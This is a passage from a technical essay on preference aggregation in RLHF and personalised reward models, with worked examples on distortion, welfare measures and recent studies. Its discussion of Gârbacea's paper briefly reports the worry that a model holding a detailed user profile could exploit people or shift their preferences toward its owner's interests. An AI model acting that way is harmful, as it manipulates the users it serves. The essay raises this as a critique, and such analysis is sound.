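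For example, suppose a model can give either of two replies to users from two groups. Reply A is a terse technical answer, and B is a fuller explanation. Experts make up 60% of users and value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. Beginners make up the other 40%. They can't follow A, so they value it at 0, and they value B at 0.5. Averaged over all users, A is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 and B is worth 0.50.

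| | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who pick A | 62% | 99% |
| Beginners who pick A | 8% | 0% |
| All users who pick A | 40% | 60% |
| Reply that wins the pooled comparisons | B | A |
| Average utility if everyone gets that reply | 0.50 | 0.36 |

At β = 5, the experts choose inconsistently because they only slightly prefer one reply, so the beginners' consistent choices decide the result. At β = 50, the experts always pick A and outvote the beginners 60% to 40%. The result changes at a β of about 16. Nash learning would do no better here, because with only two replies it also chooses whichever one wins more comparisons.

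If each group got its favourite reply, the average would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. The model at β = 50 falls 0.20 short of that. Of this gap, 0.14 arises because the comparisons don't show how much the beginners lose, and better information could recover it without personalisation. The remaining 0.06 is lost because everyone gets the same reply. Distortion measures only the 0.14, so a method with no distortion could still be worse than serving people separately.

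The result of this example also depends on how we compare people. If A and B are the only replies and we score each user's worst reply 0 and best reply 1, then A is worth 0.6 on average and B 0.4. By that measure, the model at β = 50 gave everybody the better single reply, and the model at β = 5 did not. Giving each group its favourite is still best, with an average of 1.

One remedy is to ask people how much they care about getting one reply over another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes collecting their willingness to pay, which would distinguish a beginner who badly needs B from an expert who slightly prefers A. However, a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so adding up dollars compares people in a way that favours the rich.

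### Is RLHF as bad as the worst case?

The exponential loss in the first table of bounds depends on an unusual kind of training data. Suppose β is 5 and there are three replies, X, Y and Z. Most users, 97%, value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. The other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, mostly because the 3% prefer it, while X beats Z only 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores Y above X.

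That would do no harm if the model could give everyone Z. But suppose its starting version almost never writes Z, and training has to keep it close to that version. The model is left with X and Y, and RLHF pushes it towards Y, even though Y is worth 0.03 on average and X is worth 0.19. In a similar set-up with β = 10, X can be about 600 times as good as Y.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that the problem comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and those the starting model writes. In the version of RLHF they study, which caps extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β if the two sets of replies have the same distribution. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. If the distributions differ, distortion is roughly β × B in a typical case, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the mismatch.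 For example, if some replies are a hundred times as common in the comparisons as in the model's own writing, B is about 4.6. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This is reassuring for developers who ask people to compare replies from the model they are about to train, since those should match quite well, but less so for developers who reuse comparisons of another model's replies. In either case, the result is still measured against the best single policy, which would score 0.50 in the example with experts and beginners.

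*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a starker example of what that standard leaves out. Half of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any policy that treats all users alike averages 0.5, but a model that knows which half each user belongs to averages 1. Brodkey and colleagues designed a training method that takes account of users' groups, which an assistant might learn from their settings or memory. Grouping users by age or job, for example, doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee if tastes differ as much within each group as across the population. If a group's members share a favourite reply and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

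Researchers tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person. They measured results for everyone together and for five overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and having children. For whichever group did worst, the best single mix of coffees was on average 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning served and 1.08 times as good as what the new method served. The ratio was 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often, which takes no training. Training one policy for everybody raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than no training.

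The test treats ratings as utilities, although two people who enjoy a coffee equally may rate it differently. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, which they then set aside. I would expect the new method to do less well on groups chosen without looking at the data, but it did better than Nash learning in every group they tested.

### Who loses and who gains from RLHF's errors

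An average loss doesn't show who bears it. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this as a problem of externalities, the effects of one person's actions on other people. Annotators affect others by taking part in training, since each annotator's choices change the model that everyone else uses.

They describe replies by a list of features and people by the weight they put on each feature, as we did for Ruth and Karl. A model's impact is how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with picking replies at random. Multiplying the impact by someone's weights gives that person's welfare. Suppose the features are how much a reply favours pay and how much it favours free time. Ruth's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Karl's are 0.2 and 0.8.

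| Model | Push towards pay | Push towards free time | Ruth's welfare | Karl's welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the total | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Trained with RLHF | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

RLHF lowers the pair's combined welfare by 0.10, with Karl losing 0.20 and Ruth gaining 0.10. In general, people lose if they care most about what RLHF undersupplies and gain if they prefer what it oversupplies. As long as everyone has to share one model, fixing the error is therefore not a Pareto improvement, because it would make Ruth worse off and give her good reason to oppose it.

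Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that, under two conditions, everyone does exactly as well with RLHF as with a lottery that draws a random annotator for each question and copies that person's choice. The questions in training must be like those in use, and the trained model must give each reply as often as the reward model predicts people would pick it, instead of always giving the favourite. With the experts and beginners at β = 50, this lottery would give reply A 60% of the time, for an average welfare of 0.42, which is better than always giving A and worse than always giving B.

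If annotators always pick what they prefer, the lottery gives them no reason to lie, because a false answer only matters when it replaces their own true one. But when choices are noisy, annotators can pull the model further towards their own tastes by answering more decisively than they feel. They therefore have a reason to hide the hesitation that shows how much they care.

A lottery can waste almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss from real choices in four settings, assuming fully decisive annotators. The lottery lost 16% of the best achievable total for deciding who should receive a kidney, 26% for chatbot replies, 31% for distributing donated food and 42% for trolley problems, in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. Losses were larger where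 people disagreed more.

The data on chatbot replies came from 2,387 annotators. With fully decisive choices, some of them would have been better off with a model that picked replies at random. This was true under both RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare, so maximising total welfare doesn't protect everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person, but that lowered the average, mostly because accommodating the tastes of a few annotators left everyone else worse off.

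They also ask what would happen if a developer gave slightly more weight to one annotator's answer to one question. Under RLHF, each such change can raise or lower total welfare, but the effects average to zero. If the weights were the best possible, every effect would be zero. A developer could therefore raise total welfare by giving some answers more weight and others less. But the developer would first have to work out who gave each answer and what those people cared about, and ordinary RLHF pools the answers anonymously.

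The estimates for individuals are unreliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly split each annotator's choices into two halves and calculated everyone's effects on everyone else from each half, the results correlated at only 0.39 for chatbot replies, compared with 0.90 for kidneys. They also infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a careful annotator with mild preferences may count for more than a careless one with strong preferences.

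### The case against a single reward

Anyone who trains a single reward model chooses how to combine people's preferences, often without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of contractors who don't represent the public follows an implicit rule for adding up preferences, and developers can't claim that this rule is society's.

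Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, concludes that developers should stop aggregating preferences wherever they can. The average user may resemble nobody, just as the average shoe size may fit few people. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets replies that suit them poorly in all three ways. A few thousand annotators, mostly educated English speakers from Western countries, influence replies to billions of people. When each reply gets a single score, one that everybody finds acceptable can score the same as one that half of people love and half hate.

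Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because it helps users in the minority without making the majority worse off. This holds if the model correctly identifies what each user wants and its replies affect only that user. The gain is smaller when there is a good compromise. If some people want 100 words and others want 300, a 200-word reply may suit both groups fairly well. But there is no such compromise between a technical answer that beginners can't follow and an explanation that they can.

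Gârbacea considers six objections. One is that most people are already satisfied with today's models. She replies that they have never tried a better one, and that high average satisfaction can hide an unhappy minority. Both points are fair, although neither shows how much the satisfied majority would gain. Another objection is that separate models would cost too much. She answers that developers can add a small set of adjustable parameters for each user instead of training a new model. A third is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea thinks that some, such as preferred communication style, are relatively stable, and that a system can treat others, such as how much depth someone wants, as dependent on context. A fourth is that developers should improve raw ability first. She argues that a model that can't adjust to a user's expertise is already performing badly for that user.

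Her answer on manipulation is less convincing. Critics fear that a model with a detailed profile of someone could use it to exploit them. She replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is manipulation too. But a model that fits someone badly is not using their weaknesses against them, and the two harms call for different safeguards. Elsewhere she takes the danger more seriously, warning that a system could gradually shift people's preferences towards whatever suits its owner.

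The last objection is that nobody could audit or regulate billions of differently behaving systems. Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits. Style, tone and level of detail could vary freely, while politically or emotionally sensitive topics would need safeguards. Factual accuracy and protection against harm to other people would have to be the same for everyone.

Someone still has to set those limits, and people disagree about them. Gârbacea herself cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no way of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, though she admits that it doesn't strictly apply to RLHF. If the theorem counts against a single reward model, it counts equally against a single set of limits. Suppose Ruth thinks an assistant should help people write harsh reviews of a named colleague and Karl thinks it shouldn't. Giving each of them their own rule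 doesn't resolve the disagreement, because what Ruth's assistant writes still affects the colleague.

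## How can an AI be trained to serve different standards?

To train an assistant to serve Karl by his own standard, a developer needs a reward that depends on the user as well as the reply. We can write this reward as r_u(x, y), the score of reply y to request x for user u. The obvious way to get it is to train a separate reward model on each person's comparisons, using the formula for a shared model, with r_u in place of r.

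This can represent any standard, but it needs more data than most people will supply. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in PRISM, a dataset researchers often use to study differing preferences, had only 5.7 conversations on average. Six conversations are too few to show whether Karl dislikes long hours or just disliked the wording of two replies. Most designs therefore also use data from other users.

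Many current designs date from 2024. That year, Poddar and colleagues gave a reward model an extra input, a hidden user profile inferred from a few choices. Chen and colleagues described each user as a blend of a few typical users, and Chakraborty and colleagues trained separate reward models for groups of annotators. In 2025, Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues published versions in which all users share a set of features, but each user has personal weights for them.

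### One model per group

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train one reward model for each of a few groups, without assigning people to them in advance. People mark examples of a robot's behaviour as good or bad. If group k's model gives an example the reward r_k, it predicts a "good" mark with probability 1 / (1 + e^−r_k). Training alternates between putting each person in the group whose model best predicts their marks and retraining each group's model on its members' marks.

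Suppose Karl has marked three pieces of career advice. One group's model gave his marks probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.39. The other group's model gave them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.05. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, there is an 89% chance that Karl belongs in the first. When a group's model is retrained, outsiders' marks count at 5% of the weight of members' marks, so that the model for a group of two or three people has more to learn from.

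A group model can serve Karl better than a model of his own, even though he differs somewhat from the rest of the group. For example, if a single comparison typically estimates the weight a person puts on free time with an error of 0.5, an estimate from n of Karl's own comparisons is off by about 0.5/√n. A group of ten provides ten times as much data, but more data can't bring the error below Karl's distance from the group's average, which might be 0.1 for a typical member.

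| Comparisons per person | Typical error of an individual model | Typical error of a group model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With these numbers, Karl should have his own model once he has made about 23 comparisons. The break-even point comes later if his choices are noisier and sooner if the group is more mixed.

Kim and colleagues found the pattern in the first row of the table by simulating four walking robots and 30 users, each with their own weighting of three aspects of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user marked 50 or 100 short clips. Training with three or five groups of users gave higher average welfare than either one policy for everybody or a separate model for each user. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the marks. The simulated users' preferences fitted a simple formula, so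 real people may be harder to group.

Grouping people is also more practical when a product needs safety checks. In the United States, the maker of a medical exoskeleton has to validate its software and supply clinical evidence. That is feasible for five ways of walking, but not for a different one for each patient.

### Shared features with personal weights

Instead of sharing a whole model, users can share its ingredients:

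r_u(x, y) = w_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

Each φ scores a reply on one feature, and user u's weights w add up to 1. We scored the jobs for Ruth and Karl the same way, with income and free time as the features. During training, the system learns the features from everyone's comparisons, along with the weights of each user in the data. For a new user, it only has to learn the weights.

Suppose a new user, Lena, is equally likely to give income a weight of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The system asks her to compare two jobs, each scored for income and free time, and she chooses the four-day week (5, 8) over the senior post (9, 2). If her weight on income were 0.8, the senior post would lead by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points, and she would choose the four-day week only 12% of the time. At a weight of 0.5 she would choose it 73% of the time, and at 0.2, 98% of the time. Dividing each percentage by the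 sum of all three gives the new probability of each weight. The table continues with two more choices.

| Lena's choice | Income weight is 0.8 | Income weight is 0.5 | Income weight is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (5, 8) over (9, 2) | 7% | 40% | 54% |
| (5, 8) over (8, 5) | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| (5, 8) over (9, 6) | 0% | 14% | 85% |

After three choices, the system assigns a fairly high probability to Lena being like Karl. The third choice is informative because she gave up four points of income for two of free time. Real systems allow any set of weights, usually on more than two features, and adjust the weights to fit the choices as closely as possible.

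This works only if the features differ from one another. Nobody specifies them in advance, and ordinary training tends to produce several that score replies in nearly the same way, so changing their weights has little effect. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied this in a reward model whose feature weights depend on the request, so it could give more weight to brevity in a recipe and to thoroughness in legal advice. They added terms to the training formula that reward the model for relying on few features at a time and for keeping the features' scores uncorrelated. Adjusting the weights with 50 examples of a new preference then raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 without the added terms. On a separate dataset of general preferences, however, the added terms lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

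### Inferring a profile

A system can also learn to infer a user's profile directly from their past choices. The reward becomes r(x, y, z_u), where z_u is a list of numbers that a second network, the encoder, produces from a few of the user's comparisons. These numbers need not correspond to any named trait. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together until the profiles help predict further choices.

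Lee and colleagues combine this with shared features. Their encoder turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, along with a margin of error, and then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with smaller margins:

position = Σ(m_i / s_i²) / Σ(1 / s_i²)

Here m_i is the estimate from comparison i and s_i is its margin. If one of Karl's choices gives an estimate of 0.2 with a margin of 0.1 and another gives 0.6 with a margin of 0.2, his position is 0.28. The system compares that position and its margin with those of a few typical preference styles and gives the nearest styles the most weight. The network computes a new user's weights in a single pass, without any fitting. The method predicted choices better than earlier personalised reward models on three benchmarks, for both new users and those in the training data.

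The combined margin shrinks with each further comparison, even if the comparisons contradict one another. If Karl wants blunt answers about work and gentle ones about his children, the formula may place him in the middle with a small margin. Lee and colleagues partly compensate for this. Their method gives a user between several styles evenly spread weights, and training then relies less on comparisons on which those styles disagree.

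A profile can also be written in words. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe the user, write a rubric for each request, and grade replies against it. Someone who likes long answers may want short ones while driving, and a rubric written for each request can allow for that. The final score adds the average from several such rubrics to the average from rubrics for similar users, so their tastes count as much as the user's own. The model improved on earlier ones by 2.3% on average, and the repeated grading added about 3%. Other researchers have begun to use evolving rubrics to adapt AI agents to their users.

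### A set of models that splits as people do

All these designs need to know who made each choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of people who preferred each reply. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight α, and want the set to split as people do. If 60% of annotators prefer the pro-pay advice to the pro-leisure advice, then models with 60% of the weight should prefer it too. In a formula, the set's prediction is

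p̂(A over B) = Σ α_j × [1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0]

and its error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs of replies, where p is the true share. A single model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 on this pair, and two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 have none.

The set of models can be small for the same reason an opinion poll can be. If we drew k people at random and gave each a model that matched their preferences, the expected error on any pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five models would keep the average error at or below 0.01, however large the population. In practice nobody knows people's full preferences, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time. They fit the first to the observed shares and each later one to the remaining error, then recalculate all the weights.

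On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had lower error than any single model that always picks a side could have, and the gains levelled off at about six models. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a single reward model could also represent a 60–40 split if its score gaps stood for vote shares, as in the usual formula. But an assistant trained to maximise that model's score would still give nearly everyone the majority's reply, whereas each model in a set can be used to train a separate assistant.

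How much this helps depends on how the developer uses the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or merging them into one, letting users pick the model that suits them, or drawing a model at random for each request. Suppose 60% of users want the pro-pay reply and 40% want the other. Drawing at random in those proportions makes the assistant's answers as varied as users' opinions, but gives 52% of users (0.6² + 0.4²) the reply they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone gets the majority's. If users could pick the model, all of them could get the reply they want.

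Picking has a limit, because vote shares don't show which preferences go together. If half of people like formal replies and half like long ones, we can't tell how many like both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that different populations can produce the same shares, so the set may not contain a model with Karl's combination of tastes.

### From a reward to an answer

A reward model only scores replies. A developer can use those scores to produce replies in three main ways, all of which work with a personal reward.

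Training is the most thorough method. The developer runs RLHF with r_u, the reward for a particular user or group, in place of the shared reward. This produces a separate assistant, or at least a separate set of adjustments, for each user or group.

Steering leaves the assistant's training alone and shifts the probabilities of its replies as it answers. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses the formula

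new probability of y = (old probability of y) × e^(η r_u(x, y)) / Z

where η sets the strength of the push and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the assistant would recommend Karl's two jobs equally often. He values them at 3.4 and 7.4, so with η = 0.5 the four-day week becomes e^(0.5 × 4) = 7.4 times as likely as the senior post, which gives it a probability of 88%. RLHF aims at the same distribution when β, the weight of its penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1/η. No system can score every possible reply, so practical versions approximate the formula, for example by adjusting the choice of each next word.

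The simplest method is called best-of-N. The assistant writes N replies, the personal reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The method can only choose from the replies the assistant wrote. If one reply in ten would suit Karl, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one, but if only one in a hundred would, the chance falls to 15%.

### When differences between users help

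Disagreement between people makes a single reward model worse, but it can make shared features easier to learn. Suppose all existing users weigh income and free time 4 to 1, as Ruth does. Their choices reveal only the combined score, which many different pairs of features would produce. The system can learn what pleases Ruth, but when Karl arrives, it has no separate measure of free time to weight more heavily. If some existing users weigh the two differently, their choices help the system separate income from free time.

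Kang proves a theorem about this, which depends on whether users' weights vary in every direction that could change somebody's best answer. When this condition holds, a system that just keeps refitting its model makes most of its mistakes early, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds for every method in a broad class. If the data is collected in advance and the condition holds, each tenfold cut in expected loss takes the same number of extra choices.

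The proof assumes a fixed set of users, rewards that are weighted sums of shared features, and a best answer that beats the runner-up by a clear margin for everyone. The last assumption excludes many everyday requests, for which several replies are about equally good. The ceiling can also be high. Kang's main simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 choices each, while real users in PRISM had fewer than six conversations. Kang mentions a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which reward models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones. The theorem could explain this result, but so could having too little data per person.

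### Average, worst-off and Nash welfare

If a method helps some users more than others, its ranking depends on how we combine their utilities. Three measures are common. The average counts every point equally. Worst-off welfare looks only at the people who do worst. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their utilities. Each of these invented methods wins on one measure:

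| Method | Ruth | Karl | Average | Worst-off | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Nash welfare partly avoids the problem of comparing people's points. Tripling all of Ruth's utilities multiplies every figure in the last column by the same factor, so B still wins. The zero point still matters, because adding 1 to all of Karl's utilities would make A win.

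Welfare measures can rank methods differently in real tests too. Kim and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and defined worst-off welfare as the average for the lowest 30% of users. For one robot, a version without the leak of outsiders' marks scored 0.551 on average welfare, 0.531 on Nash welfare and 0.364 on worst-off welfare. A version with the leak but a simpler encoder scored lower on the first two, at 0.512 and 0.506, but higher on the third, at 0.425. The complete method beat both on all three measures, so a developer does not always have to choose between them.

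### Whom to ask

Developers can save money by having an AI guess people's preferences from their profiles and asking people themselves only about some comparisons. The guesses are better for some people than for others, so the choice of whom to ask affects who gets an accurate model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a question of welfare. They define a person's utility U as 1 minus the average squared error in the guesses about that person, and choose questions to maximise

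Σ w_i (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weights w let a developer favour a particular group, and ρ sets how much to favour people whose preferences the AI guesses badly. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average. At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power, making the formula similar to Nash welfare. At very negative values of ρ, it is close to worst-off welfare. With ρ = −5, removing the same amount of error counts 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

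The system has to estimate its errors before it has people's answers, so it compares its predictions with those of three other AI models. If it predicts a 90% chance that Karl will prefer a reply and the other models' average is 40%, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. If their average is also 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. The system therefore puts the first case to Karl sooner. The method fails when all the models are wrong about him in the same way.

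Ding and colleagues tested this with invented people. They trained models using true answers for 20% of comparisons and guesses for the rest. These models achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement that true answers for every comparison would have brought, while the best rival method for choosing questions achieved 50 to 59%. The differences are small in absolute terms, at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of average utility.

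The choice of welfare formula made even less difference to the trained models. Doubling the weight of a favoured tenth of people and lowering ρ from 1 to −5 improved the data about that tenth by about 4 points. But when the researchers trained models on two of the datasets under four welfare settings, no measure of the models' utility varied by more than 0.13 points. All the invented people share one model, which may blur differences in the data about them. So a developer can't assume that asking more questions of people the AI understands badly will be enough to help them.

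### Can reward models judge personal fit?

All these methods depend on a reward model that can identify what suits a particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, an AI wrote one reply that included what the user wanted and another that avoided it. Human raters scored both kinds of reply highly for accuracy and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's wishes, they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

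The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right reply 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Guessing would give 50%. Several reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49 and 68%, though they were trained on a different dataset and the benchmark has only one question per user. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

In the main test, the models saw nothing about the user, so these scores don't measure how well they use what they know about a person. The models beat chance mostly because many personal wishes are things that people generally want. The replies that ignored the user's wishes were also slightly less helpful, at about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9 for those that followed them, which may have helped the models identify them. Adding the user's past questions made the models' judgements worse. When a separate model first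 turned that history into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. This suggests that a written rubric is easier for a reward model to use than raw history.

Scores on the benchmark also only weakly predict which reward model will lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among 16 candidate replies and to train a small assistant. The benchmark's ranking of the six models correlated at 0.26 with the quality of the chosen replies and at 0.37 with the quality of the trained assistant's replies. Two older benchmarks did worse, but with only six models, all of these correlations could be due to chance.

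*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalisation using real conversations. When an AI wrote profiles of people from their chats, it often generalised too far, for instance by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. AI models also selected 40 to 60% of the facts in a profile as relevant to a new request, while human annotators selected about 20%. Even among replies that used only facts the annotators had selected, the annotators rated 54.6% no better than generic replies.

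Zhang and colleagues then trained small reward models to predict those ratings. The predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, and the best general-purpose AI judge reached about 0.37. But the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, so there was little agreement for a model to learn. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers. Karl might value a reminder about his children's bedtime that all three annotators found intrusive, and a reward model that rated the reminder highly would score worse. Researchers would have to ask Karl to rate the replies himself to find out whether a model can learn his standard.

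## How much do people gain when an AI works to their own standard?

A tailored answer can beat an ordinary one because it suits the person who asked, or because it is a better answer that almost anyone would prefer. Only the first gain depends on people having different standards. An experiment that compares a tailored system with a generic one measures the two gains together. To separate them, researchers have to add a third system that has learned from people's preferences but doesn't know who is asking.

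### Estimating tastes from votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's tastes from 115,396 votes on Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The votes date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In simplified form, their model gives a reply this utility for a particular user:

U = Σ w_k × (feature k) − a × L(accuracy score) + m

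Each w is the weight that the user puts on one feature of a reply, such as its length, tables, emoji or links. These weights vary with the request, since someone may want a table for a comparison of phones but not for a poem. An AI judge scored every reply's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. L is what the average user loses from errors, and a is how much this user cares about errors compared with the average user. The last term, m, is the general appeal of the model that wrote the reply. The difference between two replies' totals determines the chance that the user picks one over the other, by the same formula that reward models use.

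Suppose reply A is fully accurate and contains a table, while reply B scores 7 for accuracy and has no table. The replies are otherwise the same. The estimates imply these choices:

| User | A's lead over B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Average tastes | 0.29 + 0.16 = 0.45 | 61% |
| Dislikes tables (one standard deviation below average) | 0.29 − 0.62 = −0.33 | 42% |
| Dislikes tables and puts no weight on accuracy | −0.62 | 35% |

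Users differ most about links, emoji and tables. The average user hardly cares whether a reply has a link, but someone whose liking for links is one standard deviation above average would pick a reply with a link over an identical one without it 81% of the time. Someone one standard deviation below average would do so 17% of the time. The average user slightly favours tables, but 42% of users prefer replies without them. Emoji are disliked by 46% of users. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter replies.

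Accuracy has the largest effect on the average user's choices, mostly because people avoid bad errors. When one reply scores 7 for accuracy and another scores 3, the average user picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. But an estimated 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy. They may care about accuracy but be unable to spot the errors, and the AI judge makes mistakes too. When a second AI judge rescored a sample, it kept only 46% of the middling replies in the middle band. The 16% estimate also assumes that nobody prefers errors. Without that assumption, Fradkin and colleagues could fit the votes equally well with a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers.

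### What serving those tastes would be worth

To measure the value of personalisation, Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with tastes drawn from these estimates. Ten models each answered 4,916 requests. The baseline gave every user the reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility. A win rate of 50% against that baseline would mean no improvement.

| How the system chooses a reply | Average gain in utility | Win rate against the baseline |
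|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models' replies for the average user | 0.25 | 54% |
| Best of ten models' replies for this user | 0.81 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told what this user likes | 1.0 | 68% |
| Best of six models' replies for this user, with and without such instructions | 1.6 | 77% |

The bottom two rows come from a smaller test with 100 simulated users and 100 requests. In this test, the system turned each user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as to be concise or to use tables. These instructions helped users about as much as a choice of ten models, and they are much easier to provide, since any user can write them.

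Nearly all the gain from these instructions came from links, emoji, tables and length, while changes in accuracy contributed little. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain. The utility formula credits a link whether or not it works, so some of those links may be worth nothing. If links were worth nothing to anyone, the win rate would fall from 68% to 61%. The system that picked the best reply for each user also chose models that averaged 63 on an index of difficult tests, compared with 70 for the baseline. Some users apparently get more from a model that writes the way they like than from one that scores higher on those tests.

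These gains are predictions, because no person voted on the tailored replies. They are probably overstated, because they assume that the system has exact information about each user's tastes and can choose among ten finished replies. When it had to learn those tastes from 40 choices, the win rate fell from 65% to 60%. When it also had to pick a model before any replies were generated, which avoids paying for nine that nobody reads, the win rate was 54%.

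The other assumption is that tastes last. The researchers treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they can't tell two users with opposite tastes from one user who wanted a table on Monday but not on Tuesday. A profile helps only with tastes that persist. Averaging the gains also assumes that a point of utility is worth the same to everyone. Ruth and Karl's points had the same weakness.

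### Agents that learn one person's criteria

A professional's standard for a piece of work can be much more detailed than a taste in formatting. For *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people, who did 20 tasks each. Half were doctoral students in computer science, who wrote abstracts for research papers with an AI agent. The other half had professional or research experience in data analysis and made charts with the agent.

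The agent produced a draft, and the person could comment on it, edit it directly, change the agent's plan or revise a rubric. A second AI turned these actions into new rubric criteria, which the person could correct. After a few rounds, the rubric might include criteria such as naming the datasets in the abstract or keeping a chart's labels from overlapping. The agent never changed for ten of the 30 people, but it adapted after every task for the other 20, either by keeping notes on each person's preferences and methods or by retraining on their corrections.

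Wang and colleagues took the adapted agent's first draft of each task, which the person had not yet commented on, and measured the share of criteria it met in the person's final rubric. They scored an unadapted agent on the same tasks with the same rubrics.

| Task and method | Unadapted agent | Adapted agent | Final version after the person's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, notes | 81.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
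| Abstracts, retraining | 82.8% | 86.5% | 91.1% |
| Charts, notes | 77.0% | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| Charts, retraining | 69.0% | 81.1% | 93.8% |

The paper's reported gains of 4.5 to 20.9% are relative increases. In percentage points, the gains are 3.7 for abstracts under both methods, and 9.9 or 12.1 for charts, depending on the method. The 20.9% figure seems to be an error, since going from 69.0 to 81.1 is a relative increase of 17.5%. With at most 19 earlier tasks to learn from, the adapted agents wrote first drafts that closed about half of the gap between an unadapted draft and the person's final version.

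The rubrics may slightly favor the adapted agents, because each one took shape while a person was reacting to an adapted agent's draft. The unadapted agent then had to meet criteria shaped by another agent's work. On 30 further tasks without this problem, the gains were smaller, at 2.2 to 5.0 points. An AI wrote the rubrics for those tasks from each person's general guidelines and earlier criteria, and an AI did the grading, so these gains don't directly measure whether people liked the results.

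Generic criteria would have hidden most of the room for improvement. The unadapted agent's abstracts met 98.3% of a rubric that an AI wrote from the task instructions alone, but 82.3% of the rubrics that had developed through use.

### PRISM-X

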